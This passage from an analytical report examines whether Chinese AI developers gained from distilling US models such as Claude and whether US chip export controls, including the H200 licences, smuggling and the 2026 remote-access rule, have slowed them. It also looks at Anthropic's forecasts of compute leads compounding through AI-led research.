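The White House added its own accusation on 23 April, when its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, wrote to federal agencies about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mostly by actors based in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns* reports that the Chinese embassy called this "pure slander".

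After Kimi K3 came out in July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of having distilled Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. It also said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026)).

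The ministry's argument about timing is somewhat persuasive for Fable. K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled access to Fable worldwide for part of that time because of new US government restrictions. Moonshot could have used Fable's outputs in the last stages of training, but could hardly have used them for most of it. The argument does not apply to older Claude models, which Moonshot could have used for months.

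The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, in advisory AA26-251A from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu AI (as Z.AI), and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies' central claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies alleged that Moonshot alone had used 18 US models.

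The agencies did not show how much distillation improved the resulting models, so they have not supported the word "core". Their case against DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the models that DeepSeek allegedly used for V3 and R1, including Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4. All four came out after the original V3 and R1. They could have contributed to later versions, but the only listed models available in time for the releases that shook the stock market were variants of GPT-4.

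The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not claim that Beijing directed them. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless".

### The cost of V3's data

The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 "misleading" because it omits the cost of distilled data. It does omit that cost, since it covers only chip time, but the agencies gave no estimate of their own.

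The data itself may have been cheap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek used a training set of about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models. Buying that many output tokens from o1, at its launch price of $60 per million, would have cost $240,000, or about 4 percent of V3's reported cost.

If "true cost" means what US developers spent building the teacher models, it is far larger. But DeepSeek didn't pay that cost, so it should not be counted as DeepSeek's own spending. It does bear on whether a developer could have trained V3 as cheaply if American models had not existed.

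### How much data the exchanges contained

Lambert assumed that each exchange with Claude contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Applying his assumption to all of Anthropic's counts gives:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
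| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion |

These amounts are small compared with pre-training data. DeepSeek V4 trained on 33 trillion tokens, so even Alibaba's total would be about 2 percent of that. But developers mostly use distilled data later, when they turn a text predictor into an assistant, and those training sets are much smaller. Lambert's team used 20 billion tokens of example answers at that stage for Olmo 3. He judged that the data from Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges could "meaningfully improve" a model.

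He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. That seems right for Claude's contribution to V4, but the count doesn't include anything DeepSeek took from other US models. The estimates may be too high for all four companies, because agents reread the same material many times and not every exchange yields a usable example.

Training on the data takes little compute at first. By the 6ND formula, training Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 85 billion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. At the speed of V3's chips, that is about 13,000 chip-hours, or half a percent of what V3's training took.

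Reinforcement learning needs much more compute than distillation, which can't replace it. The model has to learn from its own attempts, and Lambert notes that generating those attempts takes most of the compute. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese developers simply copy finished skills. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the largest gains come from reinforcement learning and that distilled examples mainly give it a starting point. Zyphra distils other companies' models too, so the author has an interest in defending the practice.

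Training a model on distilled examples before reinforcement learning can still save a lot of compute. With GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used to train R1, a model learns nothing from a question if all its answers are wrong. If a model writes 16 answers to each question and each has a 1 percent chance of being right, it gets at least one right answer on only 15 percent of questions. If distilled examples raise that chance to 10 percent, it gets at least one right answer on 81 percent of questions.

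DeepSeek has shown that a model can learn to reason without such examples. The R1 paper describes an experimental version trained from V3's base model by reinforcement learning alone. This training was less efficient and produced a rougher model. V3's pre-training text may have included some output from US models, so the experiment does not rule out all American influence.

### The steady lag and the gaps in K3's skills

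Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months. Either copying or the compute gap could produce this lag. A follower that copies would need a few months after each US release to collect outputs, train on them and release its own model. The previous section's calculation gives similar lags from the compute gap alone, assuming both sides use equally good methods.

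The timing of China's catch-up fits the copying explanation less well. SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants stronger defences against distillation, charts the gap between US and Chinese models in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, using Epoch AI's index. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, after most of that narrowing had happened. The gap then widened during the period with the most evidence of copying. Earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and SCSP warns that convergence does not prove causation.

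K3's weakness at hacking is a more specific clue. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Claude's safety filters block advanced hacking requests. Moonshot could have collected Claude's programming and general answers but few examples of serious attacks. That would explain why K3 did well on ordinary tests and much worse on the government cyber tests.

However, Chinese models are also weak at tasks that US models don't refuse. DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by nearly as much on abstract puzzles and on rewriting programs in another language as on hacking puzzles. A general difficulty with long or unfamiliar tasks would explain all three results. Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking. A stronger test would compare K3's scores on requests that Claude answers with its scores on equally difficult requests that Claude refuses.

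Some of China's progress cannot have come from copied answers. Claude's text does not show how to build Kimi Delta Attention or multi-head latent attention, and Chinese developers published those designs with supporting experiments. Such designs mainly make a given capability cheaper, while distillation can supply training examples for that capability, so the same model may have benefited from both.

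### Estimates of the compute saved

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor among several. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the benefit is hard to measure from outside.

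Epoch AI made the most careful public attempt. It looked at several cases in which one model had learned from another, including the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs:

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | PhD-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
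| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The savings varied greatly by subject. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed by several orders of magnitude on a set of mathematics problems, but only by several times on GPQA. Epoch AI guessed that distillation saves several-fold across a broad range of abilities, though probably not tenfold, and called the evidence "shoddy". Distilled models that do well on popular benchmarks may do worse elsewhere, and the cases measured savings in different units.

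Even a modest saving would shorten the lag considerably. In the previous section's calculation, a tenfold compute gap produced a lag of about 10 months when the follower's effective compute grew 18-fold a year. If distillation saved the follower a factor of three, the remaining gap would be 3.3-fold:

ln 3.3 / ln 18 ≈ 0.41 years, or about 5 months

Lambert put less weight on distillation, which he did not consider crucial to the Chinese models' later training, and he doubted that anyone could easily measure its effect in months. His view is closer to Epoch AI's than it sounds, because his estimate of the data allows for a real benefit and Epoch AI also gives other methods a large role. Neither view supports the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese strategy, though Lambert and Epoch AI did not have access to any secret evidence the agencies hold.

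### After US developers tightened access

In February Anthropic announced better detection and stricter checks on new accounts. The Alibaba campaign it reported in June began two months after the announcement and produced more exchanges in about six weeks than the three earlier campaigns combined. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but the restrictions had not ended large-scale access.

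Hiding a model's reasoning is also only a partial defence. *The Distillation Game* found that summaries of the reasoning help a student model learn, though less than the full reasoning does. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that small Qwen models could learn complex tasks from frontier models whose reasoning was hidden. In most of its tests, they did better than models trained by the standard method with access to the full reasoning.

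Chinese developers have kept releasing strong models, including K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in November. This does not show that they can do without the outputs of US models, because they may never have lost access for long. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* predicts that a real cut-off would not slow them much. US developers pay human experts to write solutions, and Chinese developers could do the same at home, though at greater cost. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* attributes distillation to a shortage of good data at independent companies such as Moonshot. The later accusation against Alibaba, which has plenty of its own data, suggests that convenience matters too.

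### Catching up and overtaking

Distillation weakens the third premise of the compute argument, that a developer with less compute can't make up the difference. By Epoch AI's estimate, distillation could make up part of a tenfold gap. But a follower that relies on it has to wait for the leader to build each new capability. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers similarly warned that heavy reliance on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

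A distilled model can sometimes outperform the model it learned from. Lambert recalls that one version of Claude Sonnet overtook the larger Opus, partly by learning from it. A Chinese developer could combine outputs from several teacher models, add its own reinforcement learning, and might then lead on particular tasks. To lead on all tasks, it would still need enough compute for that extra training and for discovering methods it couldn't learn from the teachers' outputs.

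Copying also lets the follower make some of its progress with compute the leader paid for. At Claude Opus 4.8's price of $25 per million output tokens, all the exchanges in Anthropic's reports would have cost between $11 million and $28 million, even if every token were an output token. By comparison, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. Just Security calls this a subsidy to the world's AI market at US developers' expense, particularly when the Chinese company gives its model away.

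Western developers can also learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that one legally learned from Kimi to build its own model, Inkling, while the terms of GPT and Claude forbid the same use. But leading developers gain less from weaker models' answers than followers gain from stronger models' answers.

US developers could protect their lead by selling their best models only to selected customers or keeping them for internal use. But they would lose revenue that pays for chips. Lambert expects all leading companies to keep offering general access to their models through an API, the interface that lets customers' software use them.

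## Export controls and whether they slowed Chinese developers

American developers cannot easily stop rivals from learning from the models they sell, but the US government can stop companies from selling chips to China. The second premise of the compute argument depends partly on whether export controls keep China's chip supply small. This is hard to test because the United States has changed the limits nearly every year, restricted chips have kept reaching Chinese developers, and China itself began limiting chip imports in 2026.

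### Thresholds and the chips built to fit them

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, issued the first controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, explain how the bureau decides which chips need a licence. It scores each chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

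TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, so its TPP stays about the same. An H100 performs almost 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing the data links between chips. The H800 had more than three times the threshold TPP, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second.

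In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link-speed condition, which brought the H800 under the controls. It also began to limit performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. By 2025 the main controls covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. A lower tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, and chips with a TPP above 1,600 if their density was at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just under the lower tier's limits of 2,400 and 3.2.

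| Nvidia chip | TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | Allowed until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,800 | Open to approved buyers since January 2026 |
| B300 | 56,000 | Restricted |

The B300, the best chip on the US market in 2025, had 23.6 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. It had only 3.54 times the TPP of the H800, so the 2022 rule barely limited the arithmetic speed of the chips China could buy. These ratios don't account for memory, where the H20 is strong.

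Other rules limit what China can make for itself. In December 2024 the bureau tightened its limits on chipmaking tools and also restricted high-bandwidth memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that China can generally still import the older HBM2 standard but not HBM2e or anything newer.

Policy became less predictable in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. A month earlier, it had told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an estimate that this requirement would cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales in one quarter. The administration relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20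 sales in China. Chinese regulators then questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

### The H200 and Beijing's import limits

In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this cut the gap between the best US chip and the best exportable one from 23.6-fold back to 3.54-fold. Measured by total processing performance (TPP) per dollar, the gap halved from 5.2-fold to 2.6-fold.

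The arrangement began in January 2026. According to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, the Commerce Department would review each application separately. The chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, would pass through the United States so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

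Most of the chips never arrived. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, though several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then told investors, without giving a reason, that shipments had stopped. Nvidia also left Chinese data centre sales out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

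An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the stockpile amounts to 600,000 H100-equivalents. If the figure is right, Beijing was holding back compute equal to nearly a third of China's estimated total at the end of 2025, and almost as much as Epoch AI's median estimate of everything smuggled into China up to then. But the figure comes from two anonymous people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion, six times the quarter's licensed sales, so Nvidia would have had to sell most of them earlier or leave them unsold.

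Chinese companies seem to have wanted the chips. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a mainland quote for an eight-chip H200 server in late October that was roughly triple the price a year earlier. This is weak evidence, since it is a single quote and nobody confirmed a sale at that price. Even if there was a shortage in late 2026, it cannot simply be attributed to US controls, because 600,000 US-approved chips may have been waiting in Hong Kong.

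### Smuggling

Restricted chips also reach China through resellers in other countries. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 draws 700 watts. If servers and cooling double that, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled through 2025.

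SemiAnalysis bases part of its case on public trade statistics. China records imports of Taiwanese servers worth 75 times what Taiwan records sending there. Much of the mismatch has an innocent explanation, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records their first destination, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The average values are more suspicious, since servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues conclude that at least $11 billion of AI chips reached China this way in 2026.

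An average price is not enough to identify a chip. SemiAnalysis says more detailed data supports its estimate, but it sells that data. Trade statistics also miss servers that smugglers declare as something else, so the estimate could be too high or too low. One alleged smuggling scheme, involving servers from the US manufacturer Supermicro, was worth $2.5 billion.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. The board reinstated him 11 days later. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an opinion article, reports that he told Congress in early December that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. It puts the value of restricted chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion. Nvidia's customers could have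 resold the chips to China even if Nvidia obeyed every rule.

The Megaspeed case also shows that enforcement can be slow. According to the official timeline in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy US technology, until 23 November 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that Commerce had delayed the listing for months despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Trump suggested that Commerce may have wanted to avoid upsetting relations with China.

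### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

For four years a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not buy. Export law covered the shipment of an Nvidia server to Malaysia, but not a Beijing developer's use of that server over the internet. A bill from Republican congressman Michael Lawler would extend the law to remote access. The House has passed it, but the Senate has not. Senators have also proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips, having the Commerce Department track the chips after sale, and compelling allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US limits on chipmaking equipment.

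The administration acted first, putting the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) into force on 19 November 2026. The rule controls rentals of computing power by controlling the chips used to supply it. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant amount of compute to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the drafting, according to the official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

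Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million per data centre, or per group of linked data centres. In chips, that is:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 / 56,000 ≈ 210 B300s

V3's cluster of 2,048 H800s would have been 2.7 times the limit. But 760 H100s, running at the speed V3's chips achieved, could repeat V3's main training run in about five months, though V4's would take over 14 months. The limit would therefore hinder the largest training runs much more than experiments or smaller models. A developer could also still rent from several unconnected data centres.

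The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a US company. It makes foreign chip factories check more carefully who they are making chips for, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The bureau has exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what shoppers and social media users see. It will judge applications case by case, so the rule's strictness will depend on which licences it grants.

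Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia responded at once by telling its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. They also point out that the rule left a gap, because Chinese companies can legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

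### The chips behind DeepSeek V3 and V4

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which it could buy legally until October 2023. The model therefore provides evidence about how the 2022 thresholds worked, but little about how well a developer would do under the later ones. It is less clear what other chips DeepSeek has, but SemiAnalysis believes they include H100s, which Nvidia was never allowed to sell to China.

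The evidence for V4 is weaker still. DeepSeek has described running the model on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but that does not establish which chips it was trained on. In February 2026 Reuters quoted a senior US official who said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300. The official published no proof, and the US government has an interest in blaming smuggling for Chinese successes. If the allegation is true, V4 shows that restricted chips got past the controls, and it is not evidence that Chinese developers can do without the best American chips.

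### The argument that controls work with a delay

Lennart Heim and Dario Amodei argue that January 2025 was too early to judge the controls by DeepSeek's success. Companies keep the chips they already own when a new rule takes effect, and those chips stay useful for years. Nvidia also designed new chips to fit under each export threshold, and buyers stocked up before the rules tightened again. The controls' effect should appear as frontier developers move to larger clusters of newer chips. If the world's AI compute keeps growing at its recent rate, the share held by a country that buys no more chips will fall by a factor of about 36 in three years.

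The most quoted evidence that export controls slowed Chinese developers comes from Chinese executives. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said OpenAI could put huge amounts of compute into research, while his own team used most of its compute to serve customers.

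These statements are somewhat credible because neither man gained anything obvious from admitting weakness, and Liang spoke before V3 made DeepSeek famous. But executives can also use a chip shortage to excuse a product that trails its rivals, and not all of them say they are short of chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in May 2025 that the company had enough advanced chips to train several more generations of models. A shortage may barely affect companies that stocked up early, even if others feel it acutely.

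Chinese developers' complaints about chip shortages do not show that export controls slowed their progress by any particular amount. American developers complain of shortages too, and no developer can say how its models would have turned out with twice the compute.

### The argument that controls backfired

Critics claim that scarcity forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient, and also that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Brookings made the first claim after R1's release, writing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress.

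The first claim holds only if the efficiency Chinese developers gained from the shortage outweighs the chips they lost. If they would have had three times as much compute without the controls, scarcity would need to have made their methods three times as efficient as they would otherwise have become. Even then, US developers could adopt any methods that Chinese developers published.

The evidence that chip shortages made Chinese developers much more efficient is poor. Few of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's techniques work around a limit of the chips they were using. A shortage could still have made engineers search harder for savings that would help any developer, but then DeepSeek's V3 should have cost clearly less to train than the general trend would suggest. By Amodei's figures, its cost was about on that trend, and Epoch AI reached a similar view.

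The claim about chipmaking is harder to dismiss. Huang has made it for years and told a podcast in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He argues that selling to China keeps its developers dependent on American hardware, while cutting them off pays for Huawei's growth. Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument because the controls cost it billions of dollars, but the mechanism is plausible. Customers who cannot buy the best chips buy the next best, and the maker can spend the revenue on improving them.

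Chinese analysts give a different reason for a shift to domestic chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the state-owned Global Times, reports their view that demand for affordable AI services in China could speed up the shift. They also say that tighter controls could partly limit access to advanced computing power, an effect that a Chinese state newspaper has little reason to exaggerate.

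Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Britain banned exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution but failed to stop the technology from reaching rivals in the United States and Europe. They also doubt that any gap in chip performance will last long, noting that Chinese firms already make HBM2 memory and planned to ship the newer HBM3 by 2026. Historical examples like this are better evidence that technology eventually spreads than of how soon it does. The timing matters because the compute argument's defenders want a lead of a few years, during which they expect AI to matter most.

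Beijing's handling of the H200 counts against Huang's version. Washington offered China a chip far better than the H20, and Beijing held back most of the supply to reduce its dependence on US technology. If China restricts American chips when it can buy them, selling more may not keep it dependent. Critics can reply that Beijing learned from years of US controls not to rely on a supplier that Washington could cut off. But technological self-reliance was already a priority in China's 2016–2020 five-year plan, as Jin and colleagues point out, so the controls reinforced an existing policy.

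### What each side predicts and what happened

The two accounts predict different things about lags, training runs, releases and Huawei:

| | If controls slow China after a delay | If scarcity speeds China up | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability lag | Grows as old chips fall behind | Shrinks or stays short | Grew after R1, shrank with K3, then grew again |
| Training compute | Rises more slowly than at the frontier | Stays modest because better methods suffice | V4 used about three times as much as V3 |
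| Releases | Come late, or outrun the developer's capacity | Keep pace with US releases | 16 months from V3 to V4; Moonshot could not serve all its customers |
| Huawei's output | Rises too slowly to replace Nvidia | Catches up with Nvidia | Doubling each year, but shrinking relative to Nvidia's |

The lag between Chinese and American models does not fully fit either account. It rose from at most about four months for R1 to at least eight for V4, as the delay account predicts, but fell to about five with Kimi K3. It last grew after Anthropic and OpenAI released much stronger models, and faster American progress would have widened it with or without export controls. Distillation and smuggling narrow it, since both let Chinese developers benefit from American compute.

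The size of training runs is the least useful evidence of whether export controls slowed Chinese developers, because a chip shortage and more efficient methods could both keep runs modest. DeepSeek used 2.9 times as much compute to train V4 as it had used for V3 16 months earlier, a growth rate of 2.2-fold a year. Training compute for notable systems had historically grown about fourfold a year. Either explanation could account for DeepSeek's slower growth. Anthropic, which was not subject to the chip controls, also trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than outsiders expected.

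Release dates are also ambiguous evidence of whether export controls slowed Chinese developers. DeepSeek released V4 16 months after V3 and reportedly had trouble training on Huawei's chips in 2025, but it released improved versions of V3 in the meantime. Moonshot's sales freeze after K3 is more consistent with a slowdown, though a comparison of test scores would not reflect the freeze.

Huawei's output so far supports the view that export controls have delayed Chinese developers, because it is falling further behind Nvidia's. Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory contribute to this gap, and they are separate from the rules that stop Chinese companies from buying Nvidia chips. Limits on chip sales could increase demand for Huawei's products while limits on equipment prevent it from meeting that demand. A breakthrough in Chinese chipmaking machines would quickly change Huawei's position.

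### Why no clean comparison exists

The effect of the export controls is hard to isolate because there is no otherwise identical country without controls to compare with China. Comparing China before and after the controls is almost useless too, because the first controls came in October 2022, just before the AI boom. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, and demand for AI chips soared everywhere. Any change in Chinese AI since then could reflect the controls, the boom or both.

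It is also hard to tell from the wording of the controls how many chips China received, because of stockpiling, smuggling, rentals and Beijing's own limits. The database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10 to 20 percent of China's AI computing performance. The paper suggests that the controls may have made Chinese supercomputer owners more secretive, especially any who had installed smuggled chips.

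Researchers also cannot treat the United States as a comparison group unaffected by the controls. US developers read DeepSeek's papers, Chinese developers learn from American models, and chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China may go to American customers instead. The controls could therefore widen the gap by speeding up US developers as well as slowing Chinese ones.

Jin and colleagues compared how often developers "forked", or copied in order to modify, open-source language model projects on the software site GitHub before and after major US policy announcements. Weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The gap of 0.131 amounts to about one extra fork per project every eight weeks. The gap was largest around export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips.

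Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese research shifted towards saving compute after the 2022 export controls, with more work on compressing models and running them efficiently. This is the best support for the idea that scarcity redirected Chinese effort. It does not show that the effort produced better models than China would have built with more chips, since neither forks nor research topics measure capability. Comparing two countries also removes only the trends they share. If interest in open models was already growing faster in China for other reasons, part of the difference would have appeared without the export controls. The researchers describe their results as associations.

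Evidence on chipmakers is similarly indirect. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites one CSIS study for its warning that Chinese companies can replace American components or design products around the rules, which weakens the controls over time. It cites another for its finding of no harm to innovation across thirty firms. Both could be right, because companies can keep innovating while slowly losing a market.

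### Forecasts for stricter and looser controls

Rhodium Group modelled the future instead of measuring the past. In its looser scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large US cloud providers. In its stricter one, the government enforces the limits on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The model compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms:

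| US advantage | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip output | 2030, strong Chinese chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Stricter controls | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

In the stricter scenario, enforcement doubles the gap from 6 to 1 to 12 to 1 in 2027. A doubled gap does not double the capability lag. If both sides use equally good methods and China's effective compute grows 18-fold a year, the lag rises from about 7 months to 10:

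ln 6 / ln 18 ≈ 0.62 years

ln 12 / ln 18 ≈ 0.86 years

Strict enforcement would also slow the growth of China's compute. If that growth stopped and only methods improved, at a rate of sixfold a year, a 12 to 1 compute gap would mean a lag of nearly 17 months. Controls may therefore matter more for the chips they keep China from adding each year than for the size of the gap at any one time.

The US lead in 2030 depends at least as much on Chinese factory output as on American policy. If Chinese output is weak under both policies, the lead is 17 to 1 with stricter controls and 5 to 1 with looser ones. If it is strong under both, the lead is 5 to 1 with stricter controls and 3 to 1 with looser ones. But Huang argues that strict controls would make Chinese output strong. If he is right, the choice is between stricter controls with strong output and looser controls with weak output, and the lead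 is 5 to 1 in both cases. Stricter controls would then have produced a larger lead in 2027 but not in 2030.

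## Whether a compute lead grows when AI does the research

Controls that widen the compute gap may matter more as AI models do a growing share of AI research. These models run on the same chips as other AI work, so a developer with more compute can run more of them, test more of their ideas and find better methods sooner. Those methods then produce models that are better at research. If this cycle is strong, a lead of a few months could grow to years even if the ratio of compute between developers stayed the same.

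### Anthropic's forecast for 2028

The *2028* paper argues that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". Anthropic forecasts that the US and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now. In its favourable scenario, Chinese developers cannot match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, while in its unfavourable one they stay only a few months behind.

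The forecast holds only if Washington prevents chip smuggling, ends Chinese use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, tightens the controls on chipmaking equipment and deters distillation. Washington would also have to limit Chinese access to American models, which Anthropic says Chinese developers use as tools in their own AI research.

All of these measures would hold back Anthropic's competitors. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* called the paper's timing "no coincidence".

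Part of the forecast does not depend on compounding. The paper cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the US about 11 times China's compute. If both sides have equally good methods, that ratio implies a lag of 10 months if China's compute keeps tripling each year, or 16 months if it stops growing. A 24-month lag in the second case would require a 36-fold gap in effective compute, so American methods would have to be about three times as efficient as Chinese ones. Automated research is supposed to supply that extra efficiency.

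### How much of the research Claude does

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026, with people supervising, up from under 1 percent in February. This is the best-known figure for AI's share of AI research, and Campbell (2026) reported it in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. It comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that AI companies regularly publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee it and how they divide their compute.

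Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, which measures Claude's share of the work, not its share of the progress. If the quarter of the work that Claude leads is routine, people may still have most of the ideas that matter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests something like this, reporting that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals.

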